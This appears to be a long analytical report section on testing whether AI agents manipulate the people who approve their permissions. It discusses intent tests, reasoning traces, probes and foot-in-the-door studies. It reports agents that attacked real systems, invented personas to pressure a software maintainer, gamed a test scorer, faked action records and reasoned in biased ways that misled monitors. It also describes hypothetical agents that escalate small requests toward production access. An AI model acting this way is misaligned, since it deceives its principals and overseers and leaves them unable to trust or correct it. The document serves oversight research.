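This is the subjective version of Ward and colleagues' definition. It requires knowing what an agent values and believes, which is rarely possible with a real AI system. Their behavioural version relies on an observable change instead of a comparison of values. If an agent behaves differently once a result is guaranteed, that result was one of its reasons for acting. As before, the result can be part of a larger set, as long as the set is minimal.

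For permissions, a developer could pair the agent with a principal who already approves every request without reading it. The planner would skip the small requests and ask for production access straight away. The honest agent would still send its small request, because it needs the permission for its task. The agent with both motives would also send it, so this trial alone would make it look honest. Its other motive would appear only if the developer also guaranteed that the task would succeed. Ten possible results give 1,023 combinations to try, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking every subset isn't feasible.

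The two versions provably agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it does what is best for its own goals however the investigator changes the situation. It must also depart from the alternative only when it gains something by doing so. Real agents can fail either condition. For example, a planner might keep sending small requests out of routine after they had stopped being useful, and the behavioural version would then miss its plan.

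Under the behavioural version, a system can also count as having intentions where few people would see any. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so by this standard it intended to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may cover a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent, which is close to Dennett's position. Their definition is also more precise than Carroll and colleagues' proposal that a manipulative system behaves "as if" it were pursuing an incentive, a phrase Ward and colleagues find unclear. An intention requires the same kind of causal path as a control incentive, but it concerns why the agent made its choice rather than what the agent could gain.

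### Trying it on real systems

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural version to CoinRun, a video game in which a player has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level. Getting the coin therefore wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did, even though its developers had rewarded it for that. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many places, changed its route when the coin moved, so it did intend to get the coin under this definition.

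Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They added a sentence to a prompt saying that a particular outcome was guaranteed, and checked whether the substance of the reply changed. When a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, with a warning about allergies. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to make the user seek help.

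In another trial, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana", and it began hinting at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. It therefore intended the user to say "banana", but not "apple". In a further version, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to the banana once the user had said "monkey". This trial most resembles an escalation, because the model got one response from a person to make another easier to get.

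These are individual conversations, so they don't show how often GPT-4 behaves this way, and Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes applies to them. The apple is a useful control because it shows that the model wasn't reacting to just any change in the prompt. The heart attack trial has no such control, so the news about the ambulance might have changed GPT-4's advice simply because aspirin is a more sensible topic once help is coming.

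Ward and colleagues describe a case that is hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user already knew how. But perhaps it hadn't connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. Or perhaps naming it shifted the balance between OpenAI's training for helpfulness and its training for harmlessness.

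A trial with permission requests could go wrong in the same way. If a developer tells a coding agent that its principal approves everything unread, and the agent stops making small requests, it may have been making them to get the principal into the habit of approving. Or it may have become more cautious about asking for anything once it learned that nobody was checking. The developer could tell the difference from the agent's other requests, because an agent that had been building a habit would go straight to the large request, while a cautious one would make fewer requests of every size.

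Agent C can be compared with the two CoinRun agents. If it still starts small with a principal who approves everything, it resembles the agent that ran past the coin, and under the behavioural version of the definition it has no intention to build a habit. If it instead drops the small requests with that principal and brings them back with a careful one, it satisfies the definition, even if it never wrote down a plan and its developers never wanted one. Ashton observes that some learning systems never explicitly predict the results of their actions but plan implicitly, because training makes them favour actions that lead to later rewards. In the second case, agent C would be planning in this way and would fail the intent test along with agents A and B.

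## Whether an agent's intention can be checked

Agents A and D sent their principals the same messages, so a developer applying the intent test needs evidence beyond the messages. The developer can change the agent's circumstances and watch what it does, read the reasoning trace it writes while working, or examine the computations inside the model.

### Taking away the reason to ask

Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention suggests an experiment. If an agent makes small requests in order to get production access later, it should make fewer of them when they can't affect whether it gets that access.

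In a hypothetical experiment with invented results, a developer runs a coding agent 800 times on the same maintenance job, using a copy of a company's website. The job requires some small permissions, and others would only be convenient. The developer counts only requests for the convenient ones, because an agent will ask for a permission it needs whatever its other goals are. The developer splits the runs into four groups of 200 that differ in one line of the agent's settings.

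| What the settings tell the agent | Runs with at least one unneeded small request |
|---|---|
| It may ask for production access later | 62% |
| It already has production access | 21% |
| No agent can ever have production access | 24% |
| It may ask for production access later, but no agent can ever have access to payroll | 60% |

The agent makes fewer unneeded requests once production access is either granted or banned. Either result alone would be weak evidence, because an agent with production access may assume that it covers smaller permissions, and an agent that faces a ban may conclude that the company is strict and ask for less of everything. The payroll ban is evidence against the second explanation, because it is just as strict but barely changes the agent's behavior. With 200 runs in each group, the 38-point gap between the first and third rows has a margin of error of about 9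 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

These figures would show that the prospect of production access was one of the agent's reasons for making small requests. They would be weaker evidence about any particular session. If the ban never prompts a request that the agent wouldn't otherwise have made, then 24 of every 62 sessions with an unneeded request would have contained one even under the ban. An engineer who finds such a request in her own log could then estimate a 38 in 62 chance, or about 61%, that it depended on the prospect of production access.

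The figures also would not separate agent A from an honest agent that takes on extra jobs to prove itself, since the honest agent would stop too once it had nothing to gain from them. To tell them apart, the developer can change who makes the final decision. In some runs, the agent learns that a new reviewer, who has never approved anything for it, will decide after reading the results of its work. In others, it learns that the engineer who has been approving its requests will decide without seeing the results. An agent that is earning trust should keep making small requests when the new reviewer will decide and mostly stop when the engineer will, because only the reviewer will see its work. An agent like A should do the reverse, because only the engineer has a habit of agreeing to its requests.

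The experiment fails if the agent overlooks the changed setting, because it will carry on as before and look innocent. The developer can catch some of these cases by checking whether the agent still asks for production access it already has.

Anthropic has used a related method on real cases. In 2026, several of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Investigators restarted the models partway through the original runs, edited the evidence the models saw, and checked whether they acted differently.

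One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real led it to acknowledge possible harm more often but did little to change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Any belief that it was in a simulation explained less of its behaviour than its reasoning trace suggested. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

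A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, stopped its attack in the original run as soon as it realised that the systems were real. It carried on in most of the reruns, so the original run alone is poor evidence of good judgment. Someone investigating agent A would also have to repeat the series of requests many times, because a single run can show a plan or a scruple that the model usually lacks.

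### What the agent writes while it works

A reasoning trace can be much more direct evidence of intention than a change in behaviour. If agent A had written, before its first request, that starting with the error logs would get the engineer used to saying yes, few people would doubt that it had a plan. A trace that contains no plan is harder to interpret.

Suppose that half of the agents with such a plan write it down, and that a reader mistakenly sees a plan in 1% of the traces of agents without one. Finding a plan then multiplies the odds that the agent had one by 50, and finding none roughly halves them. If only one in ten agents with a plan writes it down, finding a plan still multiplies the odds by 10, but finding none multiplies them by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. In that case, a clean trace is very weak evidence that the agent had no plan.

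How often models reveal their plans may be changing. In March, *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI had tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. OpenAI instructed the models to control their reasoning traces, for example by avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case, and they mostly failed. This was reassuring, because a model that can't keep a word out of its trace will probably struggle to keep a plan out.

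Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's monitorability, or how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from its trace, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in the trace and less likely to include incriminating information. Its score for controlling the trace rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, according to Forkast. OpenAI's model card, as quoted in The Stack, describes the fall in monitorability as "substantial".

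OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. The results therefore show what Astra can hide when told to, but are weaker evidence of what it hides unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in innocent-looking text, and overall Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. Still, agent A's trace would be useless even without deliberate concealment if A had no need to write the plan down.

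The reason for the decrease is less clear. Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly so it can do more computation before writing each word. Forkast says this makes its traces less legible. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) mainly worried that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

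A trace can also be misleading when the model isn't hiding anything. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, an explanation that matched the traces. It later concluded that Claude's statements about its beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what it actually believed. When investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic calls the original reasoning biased, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

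Biased reasoning is a particular problem for Noggle's version of the intent test, under which an agent that sincerely believes it is offering good reasons isn't manipulating anyone. An agent might convince itself that ten unread approvals show it deserves production access, because that view gets it the access. Its trace would contain a sincere argument and no sign of a plan. Such arguments can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic found that new monitors that read its models' traces would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

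Questioning the agent afterwards has the same weakness. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about whether it had known it might do harm, and admitted the possibility more readily when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its replies.

### Looking inside the model

While a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier used to detect a pattern in them. To build one for agent A's plan, a developer would collect activations from runs in which the agent had such a plan and runs in which it did not, and train the probe to tell them apart. The probe would then score each new run.

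It is hard to know which runs involved a plan. Developers can most easily produce examples by instructing a model to get its principal into the habit of approving requests, but the probe may then learn to detect the instruction instead of the plan. Or it may learn to detect any thought about whether the principal will agree, which an honest agent has too. High accuracy on the developer's own examples would not rule out either problem. A fairer check would use runs where the changed-permissions experiment had already shown that the later permission mattered, although any mistakes in that experiment would carry over to the check.

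In the real cases, Anthropic says its analyses of the models' activations "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5's statements were sometimes inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. They also weakly suggested that the research model had rationalised the evidence to continue its task. Both findings concern what the models believed about their surroundings. A plan to get a person to approve requests out of habit would probably be harder to find, because it also involves a goal and a prediction about that person.

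Any detector, whether it examines activations or text, also raises false alarms, which become a serious problem when manipulation is rare. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) measured false alarms for detectors that read only a model's output. They defined ten categories of "hidden intention", including false claims of authority, invented consensus, covert advertising and emotional pressure. They wrote instructions that made two small language models show each behaviour on certain topics and behave normally on others. They used 400 prompts per category, half of which triggered the behaviour, so they knew which of the 4,000 responses were manipulative.

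Srivastav and colleagues first tried simple classifiers, which did very badly on some categories when the behaviour appeared in an unfamiliar context. They then asked larger language models to act as judges. Some judges received a description of the behaviour to look for, and others had to decide whether the response contained any hidden intention. The table gives average error rates for four of the judges. The last column gives the share of a judge's alarms that would be correct, calculated with Bayes' rule, if the judge had no description and one response in 100 were manipulative.

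| Judge | With a description: false alarms / misses | Without one: false alarms / misses | Correct alarms at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% / 12% | 19% / 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% / 18% | 10% / 27% | 7% |
| o3 | 10% / 22% | 3% / 52% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% / 7% | 66% / 2% | 1% |

If GPT-5.4 checked 10,000 responses, 100 of them manipulative, it would catch 73 of those and wrongly flag 990 others. It was not clearly better than GPT-4.1, because it raised fewer false alarms but missed more manipulative responses. Giving the judges all ten descriptions at once helped only partly, and o3 still missed a third of the manipulative responses.

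Srivastav and colleagues regard their set-up as an easy case because each response was a single message containing an obvious example of the behaviour. An escalation over three weeks would be harder to recognise. Their "hidden intentions" also include patterns that training produces by accident, so the judges were looking for something closer to Klenk's indifference than to a plan.

### The software maintainer

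In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a difficult cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get the volunteer maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. It invented several people to press for approval, but the maintainer refused. Although the maintainer wasn't the agent's principal, the agent was seeking permission from someone with the power to grant it.

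The evidence of how the agent meant to get approval is unusually good. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning from AISI's technical report. The agent planned to delay a supportive comment from its second account so that it would read as "independent feedback rather than coordinated". It then posted the comment and thanked the second account for its verification. The agent's behaviour matched its reasoning, and an invented endorsement is not a reason to approve a request. The request was therefore manipulative under the intent test, even though it failed.

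Investigators know less about why the agent chose this route. AISI explains the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, since nobody had told the agent to deceive. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the challenge. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that the agent was neither good nor evil and took these actions because they were paths to its objective. This fairly describes Klenk's indifferent manipulator, and it is also compatible with the intent test, since the agent intended the deception as a means.

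AISI is also uncertain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub, the site that hosts the project, was probably real, but the agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Anthropic found biased reasoning in the same model, so the agent may have reached that conclusion because it was convenient. The uncertainty doesn't change what the agent was trying to do to the maintainer. But a company deciding on permissions would want to know how the agent would treat a principal it believed was real, and the uncertainty affects what the incident shows about that.

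### The attack on Hugging Face

Also in July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test required each agent to exploit one specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examined the agents' motives. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers.

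Part of the evidence about the agents' intention is that they had already found a way to work out the secret strings without using the flaw. Many were confident that their own tasks were impossible, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the string. More answers would therefore have been of little use to them, while information about the scorer might have helped. This is the same reasoning as in the experiment with production access, but here nobody had arranged the circumstances.

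OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents' motive rested on a false belief, so someone who looked only at what the test rewarded would have missed it. The same could happen with permission requests. An agent might get its principal into the habit of approving requests because it wrongly believes that past approvals count towards an automatic promotion to production access.

The rest of the evidence comes from reasoning traces. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The classifiers found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and in helping other agents in 21. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier records for about 30, though METR thinks these two motives were often hard to separate.

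METR's staff had no time to check these classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The same model also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR no longer had access to the model that powered the other 95%, so it couldn't rerun that model under changed conditions, as Anthropic had done with its own models. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of actions, although the ones METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents seemed uninterested in faking their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. That is some reason to trust the traces here, but it wouldn't apply to agents that expect someone to read them.

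In one episode resembling a permission request, an agent told the others about a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless someone objected, but it allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Nobody objected, and it went ahead. Under the intent test, the request was manipulative if the agent chose the deadline so that nobody could object in time, but not if it was merely in a hurry. A rerun in which the others could reply instantly might help to show which it was, because an agent that wanted to avoid objections would then have a reason to look for another way around them.

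### Models that recognise tests

An agent that suspects it is being tested may act more or less manipulatively than it otherwise would. A permission-seeking agent might stop making small requests because it thinks a developer is counting them. Or it might assume the principal is imaginary and exploit habits that it wouldn't exploit in a real person.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models took such actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. OpenAI likewise found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

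A company can avoid some of this by experimenting during ordinary work. It could give a random half of its agents access to a low-risk test server in advance, then compare how often the two halves make small requests they don't need. The work and the principals would be real, so the agents would have nothing artificial to notice. The company couldn't safely do the same with production access, so it would have to assume that agents seek large permissions in the same way as small ones.

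### Plans that no single run contains

In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and passed their purposes to one another. One agent that had started the main message board later handed its notes to a second agent, which had the same task and far more time left. The second agent then assigned work to many others. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR had classified, 25 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them the work or because they were dividing it with others.

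A coding agent's plan could spread across sessions in the same way. On Monday, the agent might record in a notes file that the engineer approves requests quickly after six. In a new session on Thursday, it might read the note and send its request at ten past six. The agent only wrote down a fact in the first session and may never have thought about why six o'clock matters in the second, so an investigator who looked at either session alone would find no plan. To test whether the notes affect when the agent sends requests, the developer could delete them before some of the later sessions and see whether the timing changes.

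Agent C is even harder to check because it may have no plan at all. If training gave it a habit of starting with small requests, it would correctly pass an intent test based on experiments, traces or probes, but the results wouldn't explain the habit.

The explanation would have to come from agent C's training. METR wants incident investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder, but its own work on Hugging Face did not cover this. Anthropic looked for the origin of its models' biased reasoning and found examples in training transcripts, but they didn't become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single cause. Agent C's developers might find one more easily in their records of what they rewarded.

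## Whether distortion of the principal's judgment can be measured

The effect test suits agent C better, because it needs no evidence of a plan. To apply it, researchers must measure distortion, the part of a change in approval that the evidence doesn't justify. Psychologists have run related experiments since the 1960s, though with people asking strangers for favours.

### Small favours before large ones

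Freedman and Fraser (1966) named the foot-in-the-door effect in *Compliance without pressure*. In one experiment, they telephoned housewives in California and asked a few questions about the household products the women used. Three days later they called again and asked to send five or six men into the house for two hours to go through the cupboards and list what was there. These women were more than twice as likely to agree as women who received only the second request.

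In another experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front yards. When this was the first request, 17% agreed. Among people they had earlier asked to display a small sign about safe driving, 76% agreed.

Accounts of this experiment often say that nearly everyone accepted the small sign. Macmillan Community's *The safe-driving sign study*, a post on a textbook publisher's psychology blog, disputes this and points out that the results include people who refused it. Including them makes the comparison fairer. Suppose a small request has no effect, and half of people are easygoing and accept 80% of large requests, while the other half accept 20%. Overall, 50% will agree to the large request. If only the easygoing half accept the small request and a researcher drops everyone else, the figure rises to 80%, and the small request seems to have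 worked. The results of an experiment on permissions must therefore include the principals who refuse an early request.

According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, tend to report small effects, and no one has since obtained one as large as Freedman and Fraser's. In the paper's direct replication in Poland and Ukraine, the small request made a difference in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and made no significant difference in either country in 2013. An insignificant result doesn't show that the effect is zero, because an experiment can easily miss a small one.

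Some variations of the effect are relevant to software. Guéguen (2002) found it by email, where students who had helped someone save a document in a different format were more willing to fill in an online survey. Carducci and colleagues (1989) found that answering a questionnaire about organ donation made people more willing to become donors, and that 5 questions worked as well as 20. If permission requests work the same way, one small request could have most of the effect of a long series.

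Making a larger request first can also work. In a small experiment by Chan and colleagues (2011), 12 of 20 schoolchildren agreed to do a long worksheet after a smaller request, and 18 of 20 agreed after a larger one. An agent could similarly ask for unrestricted access, expecting a refusal, and then ask only to deploy. A measure of distortion would detect this tactic, unlike a monitor that looked for growing requests.

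### Why the first yes makes a second more likely

The best-known explanation is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by watching what they do. Someone who displays a small sign may therefore conclude that she cares about road safety. Psychologists dispute how much this explains. Gamian-Wilk's *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique* defends the theory but also presents evidence for two foot-in-the-door strategies with different mechanisms. Macmillan's psychology textbook chapter *14.3 Effects of Others’ Requests* suggests that the first agreement may create trust in the person asking, commitment or compassion towards them, or in other cases commitment to a product or cause.

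Only some of these mechanisms could give a principal a good reason to approve a deployment:

| Mechanism | What the principal might think | Could it be a good reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | "It did the last job properly." | Yes, if the principal checked that job and it was similar to this one |
| Commitment to the project | "We need to finish this launch." | It may be a reason to launch, but not to trust this agent with the launch |
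| Self-perception | "I'm someone who lets agents get on with things." | No, because it says nothing about the agent |
| Wanting to be consistent | "I agreed to the last three." | Only if the new request carries much the same risk |
| Compassion | "It keeps getting stuck waiting for me." | No, though the delay may have a real cost |

Favours are different from permissions in this respect. Realising that you care about road safety is a fair reason to accept a road safety sign. Some of the people who agreed to Freedman and Fraser's large sign might have made the same choice after a day's thought. The first request raised agreement by 59 percentage points, but no group considered the large request carefully without a small one beforehand, so nobody can say how much of that increase was due to distortion.

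### How people respond to agents' requests

Software practitioners describe a similar loss of attention with coding agents. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. In the survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, and 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined.

In the same survey, 31.8% of respondents said they oversaw an agent less closely once it had proved reliable, which is sensible if they had checked its work. One interviewee had a worse reason for not reading some code, which was that they had only three hours to deliver it. Gradual escalation might work because a request only slightly larger than the last one is unlikely to surprise practitioners, and 63.6% of respondents said they look harder at a surprising request.

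These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, so they can't show whether approvals got worse. Salerno and colleagues suspect that respondents underreported how careless they had become.

Developers' approval rates don't measure distortion either. Anthropic gave a rate of 97% for Claude Code, and Salerno and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure of 93%. A reviewer who approves 97 of every 100 requests could be judging perfectly if 97 deserve approval, but if only 90 do, that reviewer has accepted at least seven of the ten bad ones.

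People can become more careful when an agent makes mistakes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants answered 20 questions about whether it could share their data with tools such as a flight-booking service. They could allow or refuse sharing, either once or always. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

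On the 15 questions where the assistant made no mistakes, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% on the 5 questions where it did. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants had fewer chances to choose any particular answer on the 5 questions. The result for "never share" is more convincing, because the share of participants who never chose it fell from 32% to 21.2% when the assistant made mistakes, even though they had fewer chances to choose it.

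Participants had to notice the mistakes to guard against them. When they wrongly thought a tool needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time, compared with about 38% when they recognised that the tool didn't need it. An agent that hides a failed rehearsal withholds information that would have made its principal more careful.

Wu and colleagues decided in advance which data each tool needed, so they could also count bad decisions. Only 18.7% of participants made appropriate choices for at least 90% of the data types they saw, even though every question came with a warning that the assistant might collect too much. No agent had worn them down with a series of growing requests. Bad approvals are therefore common without manipulation, so a company can't measure distortion just by counting them.

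### The same actions under different arrangements

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* comes closer to measuring distortion because it compares how people respond to the same requests in different circumstances. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The agent's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond its tasks and included reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

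One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the ten actions that an automatic reviewer referred to them, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set standing rules, such as always asking before spending money, and then decided whatever those rules left open.

| How permissions worked | Approval of the unrequested actions, when asked | Share of the unrequested actions that went ahead |
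|---|---|---|
| The person decided every action | 40% | 40% |
| An automatic reviewer went first | 46% | 46% |
| The person set rules first | 67% | 60% |

The 67% overstates the difference because people who had chosen a "never" rule didn't see those requests. The last column includes everyone. After statistical adjustment, the group that set rules let through 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions than the group that decided everything, with a margin of error of 12 points. The difference from the group with the automatic reviewer was less certain, and it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Assignment wasn't fully random, because the researcher recruited some extra people directly into the group that set rules.

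The prompts described each action in the same words in all three groups, so the arrangement probably affected people's judgment. People who had asked for a prompt may have seen its arrival as a sign that the system was working, and relaxed, but the experiment didn't test this. Participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three arrangements, which suggests that principals can't be relied on to notice when something has affected their decisions.

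The people who decided everything saw the most prompts and approved the fewest unrequested actions, so the results don't support the idea that many prompts alone make people careless. But the study took about 11 minutes on average, which leaves little time for a habit that builds over weeks.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

A much larger set of experiments measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and how much people changed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in each country. They tested persuasion in conversation and didn't involve permission requests.

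Participants first recorded a view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy, how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side.

In half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it only the secret goal and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants recorded their view again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition, ask to see an adviser, or give up part of a bonus to donate, invest or buy something. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers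 told participants this at the end.

A separate language model, acting as a judge, checked the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, attacks on other groups, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings or their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's responses when it had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the secret goal. The researchers didn't count cues in the finance and health conversations because they had checked the judge against human ratings only for public policy.

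More cues didn't reliably mean more influence. On public policy, the only subject where the researchers counted cues, the two versions of the model didn't differ significantly, though both influenced people more than the cards did on three of the four measures. In finance, the version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening views that people already held, but not significantly better at reversing views or getting people to invest. In health, that version reversed people's views more often than the other version or the cards did, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views.

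Individual cues gave mixed results too. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to move people in the direction it was pushing, while those in which it attacked other groups were more likely to change people's beliefs. These are only correlations, and they weren't corrected for the number of comparisons. The model might, for example, appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

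### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, and in their view all manipulation causes it. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that is bad for them. Agent B caused only process harm, because it tried to exploit its principal's habits but the principal still decided well. Agent C is harder to classify because Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, and Agent C's principal may have suffered a bad outcome without any deliberate attempt to cause one.

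One approach uses the number of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm and the change in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. The first corresponds to propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and the second to efficacy, or how much people change as a result. Neither proxy can replace the intent test or the effect test.

Cues are weak evidence of intent because they describe only the wording of a message. The messages from agents A to D contain none of the eight cues, so agent A would get a perfect score despite its plan. An honest agent could also get a bad score. If a security certificate really expires at midnight, a warning about it is useful, but an automated judge that can't check the date may mistake it for false urgency.

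The public policy experiments show that cues are poor evidence of effect. More than three times as many responses contained cues under one set of instructions as under another, but people's later beliefs and actions did not differ significantly. Training an agent to avoid all eight cues might therefore barely change its influence on principals.

Belief change is a better measure of effect, but it includes the results of honest persuasion, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". Someone who moves money into a safer fund after a good explanation of risk has changed their mind for a good reason. To separate such changes from distortion, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that received balanced information and time to consider it, but theirs read cards that argued for one side.

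### An experiment with three groups

Researchers could run the hypothetical comparison of three groups of engineers, used earlier to separate earned trust from distortion, as a real experiment. They would give each engineer a simulated company to manage and the same request for production access from the same scripted agent. They would randomly assign each engineer to see the request on its own, after a neutral summary of the record, or at the end of the agent's series.

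The researchers should run the experiment with at least two records, one with successful rehearsals and one with failures. Otherwise, they might conclude that the series does little harm when it only helped engineers reach the right answer faster.

A fourth group would help explain any distortion. Its members would approve the same number of small requests from a different agent, then receive the neutral summary and the request for production access. If they also approved access more often than the engineers who saw only the summary, a general habit of agreeing would be part of the explanation, because they would have learned nothing about this agent from approving another agent's requests.

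None of the studies described above made this comparison. The experiment with the simulated day changed how permissions worked but didn't include a series of growing requests, and Google DeepMind's experiments had no neutral summary. Research on the subject is also new. Salerno and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual requests from coding agents.

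### How many principals it would take

The number of engineers needed depends heavily on the size of the distortion. The table shows how many each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the neutral summary and the full series, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Approval after the summary | Approval after the series | Distortion | Engineers in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
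| 30% | 60% | 30 points | About 40 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | About 390 |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points | About 1,570 |

If the distortion were as large as the effect in Freedman and Fraser's sign experiment, about ten people per group would be enough. The later research makes an effect that large unlikely. If the distortion were 10 points, the three groups together would need nearly 1,200 engineers for each record tested. Google DeepMind's experiments averaged about 370 people per group, so groups of that size are achievable, but members of the public are easier to recruit than engineers who can read a deployment log.

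Testing members of the public instead would save money, but the results would be less relevant. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in India and those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Engineers at a bank may differ from survey volunteers at least as much as those groups differed from each other. Researchers also can't solve the problem by testing each engineer several times, because someone who has just seen where one series was leading will be suspicious of the next.

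### What to compare the decision with

Baselines other than the neutral summary can give quite different answers. In the experiment with the simulated day, the researcher counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't call for it. One such action was phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and 98 of the 109 people who saw the request approved it. By the task standard, all 98 made a mistake. But the call was harmless and possibly useful, so many of them might have approved it after careful thought.

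The same experiment also compared people's decisions with preferences they had stated beforehand, which makes their own judgment the standard. In the groups that decided every action or had an automatic reviewer, decisions matched those preferences about 75% of the time. We can't tell from this figure how many of the other decisions were distorted, because each person had judged only two examples of each kind of action beforehand, and people can change their minds for good reasons.

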